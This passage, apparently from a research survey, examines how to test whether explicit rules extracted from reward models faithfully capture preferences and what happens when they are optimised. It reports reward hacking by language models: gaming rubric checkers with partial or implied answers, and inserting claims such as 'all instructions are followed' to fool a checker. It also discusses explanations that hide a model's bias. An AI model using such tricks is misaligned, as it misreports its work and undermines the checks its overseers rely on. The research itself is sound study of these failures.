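Some of the four results are more alarming than others. The credit models had gaps of only 1 to 4 points, so there was little bias to hide. The reoffending models had gaps of 14 to 31 points, and their explanations had the lowest fidelity. Concealing a large bias seems to reduce fidelity somewhat, but an auditor who sees 81% fidelity can't tell whether the cause is concealment or a model that is hard to summarise.

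Aïvodji and colleagues attribute the problem to the Rashomon set, which is all the explanations that are nearly as faithful as the best one. If these explanations vary widely in unfairness, whoever publishes one can choose how unfair the model appears. Aïvodji and colleagues therefore suggest searching the whole set and reporting the range of unfairness. In the length and care example, the equivalent would be to report that weights on length from 0 to 2 fit the 950 ordinary pairs equally well.

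Rules for a reward model can mislead without anyone intending it. A language model that proposes reasons for a preference is likely to propose reasonable ones, so it may say a response was preferred for being "more careful" when the reward model favored it for being longer. If the more careful response is nearly always the longer one, fidelity can't expose the mistake.

### Changing one attribute at a time

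A more direct test, which measures causal agreement, is to create the missing cases. An evaluator can make an answer longer but no more careful, then make the original more careful without changing its length, and check whether each edit raises the reward model's score. If only the second edit does, the model responds to care rather than length.

For an attribute such as length, the quantity of interest is the average effect on the score,

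effect = average of R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀),

where R is the reward model, x is the prompt, and y₁ and y₀ are versions of a response that differ only in having or lacking the attribute. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show how easily an evaluator can get this wrong. Comparing the average scores of existing long and short answers also measures everything else that differs between them. Having a language model rewrite each answer is better, but the rewriter tends to change things that nobody asked it to change.

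Their own example starts with a film review that is full of typos and begins with "It". A reward model scored it −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to make the review start with a consonant, but it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. To correct for this, they had the rewrite rewritten to start with "It" again, and this version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, neither of which has typos, gives the correct effect of zero.

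To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. The more typos they added, the larger the false effect became, both when they compared existing reviews and when they compared originals with single rewrites. With the double rewrite, the effect stayed close to zero. They then applied the double rewrite to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison had given. The well-known bias of reward models towards length may therefore be largely an artefact of how people measured it.

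The proof that the double rewrite works assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the edit, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the attribute's effect. The first assumption may hold less well for length, because a rewriter that expands an answer has more opportunity to add substance than one that shortens it.

He et al. test explanations of single preferences by adding the proposed behaviour to one response and removing it from the other. They don't use double rewrites, but requiring both edits to work offers some protection. If the rewriter also polishes the text in a way that raises every score, a wrong reason may pass the first test but will tend to fail the second.

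They tested reasons for 300 new response pairs from each of three reward models. The table compares GPT-4o, which simply proposed reasons, with a small explainer that they had trained on the results of earlier edits. "Predicts" is the share of cases in which the reasons correctly predict which response the reward model preferred, and "passes" is the share of reasons that pass both edits:

| Reward model | GPT-4o predicts | GPT-4o passes | Trained explainer predicts | Trained explainer passes |
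|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 74.6% | 35.6% | 91.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 79.2% | 35.0% | 86.2% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 76.9% | 38.1% | 86.8% | 42.9% |

GPT-4o's reasons predicted the preference about three quarters of the time, but little more than a third of them passed both edit tests. A quarter would pass if every edit moved the score up or down at random. Training improved both figures, but even where the reasons predicted 92% of preferences, fewer than half passed. Some failures may be due to clumsy edits rather than wrong reasons.

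Evaluators can also find what a rule set leaves out by editing attributes that the rules never mention. For example, switching a defendant's recorded race would sometimes change the bail model's decision, but never the decision predicted by the innocent-looking explanations. For a reward model, evaluators can change a detail about the user in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) used such pairs of prompts and found that a reward model reacted to demographic cues that were irrelevant to the task. A model can still pass this kind of test if it relies on a proxy. If the bail model had used postcodes instead of race, switching the recorded race would not have changed its decisions.

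### Planting the answer

Nobody knows the true reasons for a real reward model's decisions, so researchers can't tell how many of those reasons an extraction method found. They can avoid this problem by planting a preference in the data and trying to recover it, as Findeis and colleagues did with their synthetic datasets. Success shows that the method can find rules of that kind, though real preferences may be much messier.

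Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, ran a larger test of this type. They took five existing reward models as the known answer and used each to train a language model. They then tried to reconstruct the reward from behaviour alone, by comparing the language model's responses before and after training. For each prompt, a new network receives one response from the trained model and several from the original, and learns to give the trained model's response the highest score. It picks response i with probability

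exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(R(x, yⱼ)).

The reconstructed reward can't be unique, because only the differences between scores matter, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, and aim only to find one that explains the change.

They compared the reconstruction with the known reward in three ways. Rank correlation measures how similarly the two rewards order the responses, with 1 for identical orders. Agreement on pairs is fidelity, and the top-10% overlap shows whether the two rewards favour the same responses most strongly. They also trained a new language model on the reconstructed reward and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original trained model, where a win rate of 50% means that neither is better:

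| Known reward | Rank correlation | Agreement on pairs | Top-10% overlap | Win rate of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 45.8% |

The correlation of 0.89 in the paper's abstract is the best of the five, which average about 0.86. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 response pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, and improved little with more data.

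On average, the reconstructed reward disagreed with the known one on about one pair in seven, yet the models trained on the two rewards gave answers of almost equal quality. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence that two models learned the same standards. According to the paper, the models trained on the reconstructed reward kept 96% to 99% of the improvement from the original training. Its average scores suggest about 94%, since the known reward rose from 2.15 to 4.55 in the original training and to 4.41 in the repeat.

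These figures show how well the method recovered a neural network's scores, not whether it recovered readable rules. Beigi and colleagues also split the reconstructed reward into features with a sparse autoencoder, and used known examples of bad behaviour to find the features responsible. For a reward that favoured long answers, they found 22 such features in four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. A score based on these features separated padded answers from others better than length alone did (AUC 0.88 against 0.79). This is encouraging, but because the search started from examples of the fault, it doesn't show that the method would find a fault nobody had thought of.

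Applying a test to a model whose reasoning is known can also show that the test is faulty. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) used decision trees, whose decisions anyone can trace to particular pixels, to check four measures of whether an explanation correctly identifies the parts of an image that a model relied on. The measures work by altering parts of the image and tracking changes in the model's output, much like the edits to responses. All four wrongly scored the correct explanations as unfaithful, and the best was 30% away from the value for a perfect explanation. Part of that gap may come from how the study defined the correct explanation, because a tree shows which pixels it used but not exactly how much each one mattered.

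A planted test could check whether a method for extracting preference rules confuses length with care. A researcher could keep real response pairs in which the longer response is also the more careful one 95% of the time, replace the human labels with those of an imaginary annotator who judges only by care, and count how often the method reports a preference for length.

### Asking the people described

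People can check rules that are supposed to describe their preferences. *From Weights to Words*, by Wojtowicz and colleagues, builds this check into learning the preferences. They also ask people about specific inferences, which is more demanding than checking whether a feature and an annotator's written explanation concern the same topic, as Movva and colleagues did.

The method first finds a small set of readable dimensions for a domain such as films:

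1. It samples pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option.
3. The reasons are the raw material for a second step, in which a language model condenses them into ten or fifteen dimensions with a label for each end. Emotional depth, for example, runs from "Emotionally Neutral" to "Highly Emotional".
4. A language model compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into scores.
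5. A regression finds the direction in embedding space that best predicts the scores on each dimension.

In the experiments, each option was a list of 4,096 numbers and each participant made 20 choices. Countless combinations of 4,096 weights would fit those 20 choices perfectly. The method estimates only ten weights, one for each dimension, so it rules out most explanations that a human observer would never consider.

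Wojtowicz and colleagues ran one experiment on everyday moral dilemmas, with 450 participants, and one on films, with 449. For the one-third of participants who only made choices, the ten readable dimensions predicted held-out choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for the dilemmas and 6.8 for the films. A stricter comparison used the ten directions along which the options vary most, which have no names or meanings. The readable dimensions did better than these on the dilemmas and about equally well on the films. Using readable dimensions therefore did not reduce accuracy, but for films, their accuracy is not evidence that they are people's actual reasons.

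The other participants saw three of the model's inferences in words after each choice. Some could confirm or remove each inference, and others could move it to a different level on a five-point scale from "skip" to "love". The model then chose its weights θ to minimise

prediction loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²,

where θ̄ is the set of weights that the participant's answers imply. The λ term keeps the weights small, and μ determines how strongly the answers pull on them. With μ at zero, the model learns from the choices alone.

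Afterwards, participants compared two summaries of their preferences, one from a model that used their feedback and one from a model that didn't. They also rated a prediction from each. In the table, a positive number favours the model with feedback:

| Domain and type of feedback | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for its summary | Difference in rating of its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
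| Dilemmas, confirm or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | +2.3 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, confirm or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, choose a level | +2.6 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

Every difference except the −0.7 was statistically significant. Feedback helped less as the model saw more choices.

The study also reports that the dimensions capture 14% to 17% of the variance for dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% for chatbot responses. These figures measure how much of the difference between options in embedding space lies along the chosen dimensions, whether or not that difference affects anyone's choice, so they don't measure completeness. For example, two films can have very different embeddings because of their casts and plots, while a viewer chooses between them only by how funny they are. A single dimension for humour would then capture all of that viewer's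 preference but little of the variance.

The film participants who could confirm or remove inferences clearly preferred summaries based on their feedback, even though the feedback did not improve predictions of their choices. The comparison isn't exact, because Wojtowicz and colleagues selected the settings for the accuracy figures afterwards, while participants judged summaries made with the original settings. Even so, people may favour a summary because it repeats what they have just told the model or describes the viewer they would like to be. Researchers could check this by showing each participant another person's equally well-written summary and seeing whether they reject it.

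## What optimisation does to small disagreements

Rules can predict people's choices well, and be accepted by those people as a fair description, but still be unsafe to optimise. Suppose a rule set overrates one response in twenty. When the rules only describe choices, the responses come from elsewhere, and one in twenty is overrated. When a system optimises for the rules, it searches for responses that score highly, which favours the overrated ones, so the errors appear far more often in its output than they did when the rules were tested.

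### Choosing the best of n

The simplest kind of optimisation is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, the rules score them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Suppose the rules overrate a share e of the model's responses. The chance that n independent responses include no overrated one is (1 − e)ⁿ, so the chance that they include at least one is

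1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Responses (n) | e = 5% | e = 1% | e = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 19% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 56% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 96% | 47% | 6.2% |

A rule set that overrates 5% of responses can still score well on a fidelity test. Even if the rules rank those responses above all others and the reward model ranks them below all others, the two disagree on only 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of random pairs, so fidelity is about 90%.

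The table gives the chance that the user receives an overrated response in the worst case, where an overrated response always wins if there is one. For a milder case, suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the rules score every response correctly except for 5%, which get 2 extra points. One response in 100 is then overrated and scores above 10, which no correctly scored response can do. The chance of at least one of these among n responses is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If there are none, the winner is still overrated about 5% of the time. Overall, the winner is overrated 19% of the time with 16 responses and 50% of the time with 64.

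In this example the damage is small, because an overrated winner is only 2 points worse than its score. If the rules instead gave top scores to a few terrible responses, the search would find those just as reliably.

### The C-times bound

The same reasoning extends to any kind of optimisation. Write p(x) for the probability that the test distribution produces case x, and q(x) for the probability that the optimised system does. If q(x) is at most C × p(x) for every case, then

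Σ q(x) × error(x) ≤ C × Σ p(x) × error(x).

The left side is the system's expected error, and the sum on the right is the error measured in the test. So if the system produces each case at most C times as often as the test did, its expected error is at most C times the measured error.

For best-of-n, C is at most n, because a response must be drawn to win, and n draws are at most n times as likely to include it as one draw is. With a measured error of 5%, the bound is 80% for 16 responses and 320% for 64, which is useless because it exceeds 100%. To guarantee that at most 5% of winners are overrated at n = 64, the measured error must be no more than about 0.08%. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3,800 random tests with no overrated responses.

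Training can change a system's behaviour much more than selection does. If a trained model uses a phrase in 10% of its answers and the original model used it in one in a million, C is at least 100,000. If the test distribution could never have produced the phrase, no finite C exists and the bound gives no guarantee. Naturally occurring shifts can also produce unfamiliar cases, but they don't systematically favour cases where the rules are wrong.

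*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) also uses the average of q(x)/p(x) over the system's outputs, which can be far smaller than the maximum. The expected size of the scoring error is then at most √(average ratio × mean squared error in the test). If the average ratio is 4 and the root-mean-square test error is 0.1, the expected error is at most 0.2.

They also prove that more samples can make best-of-n worse. Their upper bound on how far the chosen response falls short of a good one has two parts. The first shrinks roughly as 1/n, because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The second grows as √n times the typical scoring error, and they construct cases where the actual shortfall grows that fast, apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling n therefore roughly quarters the first part and doubles the second.

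Their remedy accepts a response with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds a threshold. This limits how much more likely any response can become, which keeps C finite no matter how many samples the system draws. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, but their method avoided the fall.

### When the target starts to mislead

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They paired true rewards with imperfect substitutes, or proxies, and trained agents on the proxies with increasing intensity. In 19.3% of experiments,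 the true reward rose and then fell. The effect was common but far from universal, although the proxies were random mixtures rather than extracted rules.

Their explanation is geometric. For example, a writer has limited effort to divide between detail (d) and checking (c), with d + c at most 1. The true value of the result is d + 2c, but its score under the rules is 2d + c. Starting from zero, the fastest way to raise the score is to add two parts detail for each part checking, which also raises the true value. The effort runs out at d = 2/3 and c = 1/3, where the score is 1.67 and the true value is 1.33. After that, the writer can raise the score only by moving effort from checking to detail. When all the effort goes to detail, the score reaches 2 and the true value falls to 1.

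Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls. Training stops when the proxy score's rise per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's weight vector, where θ is the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward. For the writer, θ is 37° and the threshold is 1.34. This rise is 2.24 until the effort runs out and 0.71 afterwards, so training stops at the best point on its path. In the experiments the rule prevented every fall, but it often stopped training too soon and lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average. It also needs a reliable limit on θ, and it no longer protects against a fall if that limit is too low.

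The newer *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as training on a proxy that tracks the true reward on an initial system's behaviour, and ending up with less true reward than that system had. In one of its examples, on traffic control, average speed is a good guide to commute times as long as people drive normally, but a policy that maximised average speed did worse than typical human driving. By this definition the writer is not reward hacking, since its true value of 1 is still higher than the starting value of 0.

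Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation r. They prove that the true reward improves by at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²),

where g is the rise in the proxy score and χ² measures how far the system's behaviour has moved from where it started. Both rewards are in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.9, which corresponds to a fidelity of about 86% if the two sets of scores follow a joint bell curve. If the proxy score rises by 1 and χ² is 2, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.46. If χ² is 10, the formula gives −0.41, so the true reward may have fallen. The fidelity is the same in both cases, and only the distance travelled differs.

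Across five environments, including traffic, a pandemic and language model training, Liu and colleagues' method did better in the worst case than an earlier one that simply penalises movement, and it stayed competitive on the true reward. But they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r, and their choices ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. The guarantee also doesn't cover behaviour that the initial system never shows.

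One version of the method suits weighted features because it reports the feature weights under which the trained system would do worst. Someone who maintains a rule set could read these weights as a list of the rule set's weak points. This version lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on features it did not include, which is also the case when a rule set is incomplete.

### Why an accurate reward can be a poor teacher

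A training target has to avoid mistakes and give the system a direction for improvement. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that accuracy doesn't ensure the second, because it doesn't measure the gap between two scores. If a reward gives almost the same score to every response the language model is likely to write, the scores provide little signal for training.

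They measure this separation as reward variance, the variance of the scores across the model's own responses to a prompt. They prove that, even with a perfectly accurate reward, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3), so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer.

For their experiments, they used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five others on its verdicts, with different proportions of responses from the language model they wanted to improve. They also compressed the true reward's scores without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward with low variance. All the rewards were on a common scale:

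| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

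Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. For the first couple of passes through the data, even training on the true reward was slower than training on one of the imitations. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed reward, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but to raise the true reward slowly. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

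Accuracy mattered more as training went on. When the language model trained on an imitation of the true reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. The rewards that did well on other models' responses but badly on the language model's own trained it poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A fidelity test for rules that will serve as a training target should therefore use responses from the system that will train on them, and should be repeated as that system changes.

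Low variance is a particular risk for short rule sets. If the score is the number of principles satisfied, five principles allow only six scores. On a prompt where all 16 responses satisfy the same four principles, the rules give the optimiser no direction, although the reward model they came from may separate the responses clearly. Small score gaps don't affect best-of-n in the same way, because it uses only the ranking, and a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for it.

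Variance also depends on which language model is learning. Razin and colleagues found that different language models did best with different reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that results can drop significantly when the reward model and the language model come from different families, so the reward model that scores highest on a benchmark isn't always the best choice.

### Are explicit rules harder to exploit?

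There is a reasonable case that they are. A learned score can depend on anything in the text, including unintended regularities, while a rule is a specific yes-or-no test. *AutoRule* makes this argument and tests it by using extracted rules in training.

The rules came from 256 preference pairs. During training, a small language model checked each response against every rule, and the share of rules satisfied became part of the reward. Individual rules agreed fairly well with the recorded preferences, on average more with human experts' labels than with a language model's. When the checker judged the same response against the same rule 100 times, it gave its more common answer about 83% of the time, so two such judgments could conflict in up to 28% of cases. The training runs turned off the randomness in the checker's answers, which makes its mistakes consistent but doesn't remove them.

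The model trained with the rules won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after a correction for length, while the best model trained without them won 16.8%. To look for reward hacking, *AutoRule* extended training to two passes through the data. Win rates on familiar prompts began to fall for two of the three runs without rules but held steady for the run with rules. On a separate benchmark, the run with rules finished about 5 percentage points ahead of the others.

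This is weaker support for explicit rules than it first appears. The rules were never used alone; their score was added to a learned reward model's score. The third run without rules, whose settings were chosen to control length, also held steady on familiar prompts. Language models did all the judging, and the tests for reward hacking used only 128 prompts, so win rates near 20% have a margin of error of about 7 points.

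The researchers also added their own instruction that the checker pass a response only if it was concise. In two variants that dropped this instruction, the scaling of the rule score, or both, the length-corrected win rate fell to 14.5% and 16.5%, no better than the best run without rules.

Stronger evidence points the other way. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on nothing but explicit criteria. Each medical or science question had its own rubric, a weighted list of things that a good answer should contain or avoid, and a language model acted as the checker. A panel of three stronger models then reviewed the checker's decisions. The last column of the table shows, among criteria that the trained model had newly satisfied according to the checker, the share that all three panel members rejected:

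| Checker and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28% throughout |

An executor that agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria before training was thus wrong about most of the new credit it gave by the end. The trained model gained this mistaken credit by satisfying only part of a compound criterion, implying what the criterion required it to state, or mentioning the right topic without making the right claim. Each pattern accounted for about a third of cases. The better checker made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

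The problem remained even with a good checker, because the rubrics were incomplete. After training on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher on completeness but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

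Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a plausible cause. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong. The evidence is correlational, and no people judged the answers. The rubrics also weren't extracted from preferences, though rules extracted from preferences could easily have the same imbalance.

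People can repair explicit rules, which is a clear advantage. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the checker. Adding two criteria for detecting such tricks fixed the problem in those experiments. A more general method, from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each training step so that the model can't rely on a fixed template. This makes a given list harder to exploit, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

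Explicit rules are easier to inspect and correct than a learned score once someone notices that they are being exploited, but the evidence doesn't show that they are harder to exploit. Noticing the exploitation requires a judge who isn't using the same rules.

### The direct test

The most direct way to find out whether a rule set can replace a reward model is to train a language model with each. A developer trains one copy of the model on the rules and another on the reward model, using the same prompts and procedure. People then compare the two copies' answers without knowing which copy wrote which.

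Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of experiment with nine reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, and their design is a good template. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired its favourite response to each prompt with another from a random place in its ranking, then trained a separate copy of Llama on those pairs. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 blind votes over six days.

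The best copy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, which means the best would win about 56% of direct comparisons between them. The untrained model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. A developer could include rules in such an experiment simply by having a rule set and its executor choose the pairs for a tenth copy.

Of the quicker measurements Frick and colleagues tried, accuracy on human preference pairs best predicted the outcome. This doesn't contradict Razin and colleagues, because the training method used only the reward models' rankings and ignored the size of the gaps between their scores. Accuracy predicted the outcome even better, with a correlation of 0.80, when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompts. They suspect that training exploits any weak area. For a rule set, fidelity on the worst topic may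 therefore be more informative than average fidelity.

The test needs about 2,000 votes per pair of models to get a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Each pair in the experiment received about 190, which gives a margin of 7 points. The test also needs the untrained model as a baseline, since two systems could tie because neither learned anything. A second copy trained on the reward model with a different random seed is needed to show how much two runs differ by chance. Even then, the result applies only to that language model and that training method. Frick and colleagues point out that methods which generate new responses during training may exploit a reward more than theirs did.

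A version using best-of-n sampling takes less compute because it requires no training. The rules and the reward model each score the same n responses (4, 16 or 64), and people compare the two top-scoring responses wherever they differ. If the rules' top response loses more often as n grows, the search is finding responses that the rules overrate and the reward model doesn't.

A tie in either version would show that the rules are about as good a target at that strength of optimisation, but not that they capture the same standards. The rewards that Beigi and colleagues reconstructed illustrate this difference. Voters can also miss or even favour faults that both systems share, as the votes against refusals on LMArena show. Experts should therefore judge some of the comparisons by checking facts and safety, not just by picking the answer they prefer.

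## How much agreement would make the rules an adequate specification of values

In one study of models for tabular data, a rule counts as a description of a model when, among other conditions, the kappa between them reaches 0.8. A specification of values has to meet a harder standard, because a system will act on it. The four main views differ on what that standard should be. The first is to base it on the noise ceiling, and the second is to base it on how serious the errors would be. The third is that no agreement figure could ever be enough, and the fourth is that incomplete rules are acceptable if there is a sound procedure for the cases they don't settle.

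### Matching people as well as the noise allows

On the first view, rules are adequate once their accuracy reaches the noise ceiling, which is the highest accuracy any predictor could achieve given how much people disagree. This view is appealing because nothing more can be learned from the labels at that point.

Taken strictly, this is a demanding standard. A predictor reaches the ceiling only by giving the majority's verdict on every pair, so rules that truly got there would have no blind spots, at least by the majority's lights. The trouble is that nobody can measure accuracy finely enough to know. Suppose the rules are always wrong about one kind of case, which makes up a share s of all pairs, and a fraction q of people agree on the right verdict there. The rules then fall short of the ceiling by

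shortfall = s × (2q − 1).

Suppose the kind makes up 0.5% of pairs, 95% of people agree about it, and the rules give the opposite verdict. The rules' accuracy then falls 0.45 percentage points short of the ceiling. A test on 8,700 pairs has a margin of error of about 1 point, and estimates of the ceiling are often less precise than that, so the rules could seem to have reached it. The Moral Machine rules similarly sacrificed humans to save animals in a few rare dilemmas, which barely reduced their accuracy.

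Careless labelling makes such errors harder to see. If half the annotators answer at random, agreement drops from 95% to 72.5%, but even perfect rules would reach only 75%, so the same errors produce a shortfall of 2.5 points instead of 5.

One fix is to require the rules to reach the ceiling on each kind of case separately. Rules that are always wrong where 95% of people agree will match only about one label in 20 there, so a very small test would be enough to detect them. But this works only for the kinds of cases someone thinks to test, and the errors that matter most may be in other kinds.

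The ceiling also counts a lasting minority view as noise. In the controversial kidney dilemmas, most of the apparent noise came from stable differences between participants. Rules that reached the ceiling would still give the majority's answer every time. This may be a reasonable way to settle such questions, but it needs a justification beyond the accuracy figure.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of errors

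The second view ties the required agreement to what the rules are for and how much their errors would cost. Let p_k be the share of cases with errors of kind k, and c_k the cost of each. Then

expected loss per case = Σ p_k × c_k.

Suppose rule set A gives the wrong verdict on 2% of cases, at a cost of 1 each. Rule set B is wrong on only 0.5%, but a fifth of its errors cost 1,000 each:

| Rule set | Agreement | Errors costing 1 | Errors costing 1,000 | Expected loss |
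|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 2% | none | 0.02 |
| B | 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.004 |

B has the better agreement and about 50 times the expected loss.

The same formula gives the error rate that a developer can accept. If the tolerable loss is L per case and one kind of error causes a loss of c, that error can occur in at most L / c of cases, even if the rules make no other errors. With L at 0.02, errors that cause a loss of 1 can occur in 2% of cases, and errors that cause a loss of 1,000 in only one case in 50,000. By the rule of three, showing that the rules meet the second limit would take about 150,000 random tests with no such error.

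Knowing where the costly errors can occur makes the job far easier. Suppose they are possible only in questions about medicine doses, which make up a share w = 0.5% of use. The error rate within those questions can then be as high as

L / (c × w) = 0.02 / (1,000 × 0.005) = 0.4%,

and about 750 clean tests on dose questions are enough.

These expected losses depend on how bad each error is, which is a value judgement. Somebody has to decide that a wrong dose is as bad as 1,000 clumsy answers. But the comparison between A and B doesn't need the exact figure. If a wrong dose is as bad as c clumsy answers, B's expected loss is 0.004 + 0.001c, which is higher than A's whenever c is above 16. People who set c at 100 and at 10,000 would both choose A.

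The weight given to each error can't come from the rules being tested, or from score gaps in the reward model they were extracted from, because that model's standards are also in question. Some people would reject adding up weighted errors at all, because enough small benefits could then make up for a death. They could set a separate limit on the most serious errors that stays fixed regardless of gains elsewhere.

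### How engineers set the standard of evidence

Engineers face a comparable decision when they use a computer simulation in place of physical tests. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for judging simulations of medical devices, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its own guidance on it. In the FDA's webinar on that guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), Pras Pathmanathan explains that the required rigour depends on "model risk", which combines how much the decision relies on the model, compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Model risk helps determine how many physical samples to compare with the simulation, from a single sample to a large, statistically relevant number. A medium risk could justify a number in between.

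That guidance excludes pure machine-learning models, but the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft, applies the same ideas to AI models that produce evidence about drugs. It has two invented examples:

- A drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. An AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose and which need 24 hours of monitoring in hospital. Reliance on the model and potential harm are both high, so the model risk is high.
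- An AI system inspects images of vials to check that each contains the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the potential harm is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, which keeps reliance on the model low and makes the model risk medium.

The draft recommends stricter acceptance criteria for high-risk models but doesn't specify a threshold. Pathmanathan also leaves the level of credibility to be decided case by case, and says the final decision takes clinical and engineering judgement. The standards therefore support setting the threshold according to how serious the consequences are, but leave the exact number to the people responsible.

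They also account for other safeguards, which the expected-loss formula leaves out. If an independent check catches 90% of wrong doses before they reach anyone, the rules can produce ten times as many, or one in 5,000 cases instead of one in 50,000. But the check has to catch errors that the rules miss, and a second language model trained on similar preferences may well miss the same ones.

### Faithful to the wrong standard

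One argument for the third view is that the source may be wrong. Rules with 100% fidelity to a reward model trained on LMArena votes would reproduce the voters' preference for some toxic answers over refusals. If a developer counts only disagreements with the reward model as errors, a bad verdict that the rules and the model share adds nothing to the sum in the cost formula.

So the evidence that the standards are acceptable has to come from outside the model and its labels. Explicit rules help because a reader can reject a bad one, such as a rule that favours toxic answers over refusals. Correcting the rule should lower fidelity. If the correction reverses the reward model's ranking on 3% of pairs, the best possible rule set has a fidelity of at most 97%, and a higher score would mean that some of the bad preference remained.

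Reviewers should judge the verdicts on individual cases as well as reading the rules, especially cases chosen to show the effect of features the rules never mention. The law students who trusted a biased bail model had read highly faithful rules that omitted race and gender.

### Can anyone write values down?

A more radical argument is that no finite set of rules could capture a person's values, even if the source were perfect. Its best-known statement is McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell, a philosopher in the Aristotelian tradition, treats virtue as a form of knowledge, in that a kind person reliably sees what a situation requires. He denies that this knowledge consists of general principles that can be combined with the facts of a case to deduce a verdict. An executor that mechanically applies a constitution reaches its verdicts by this kind of deduction.

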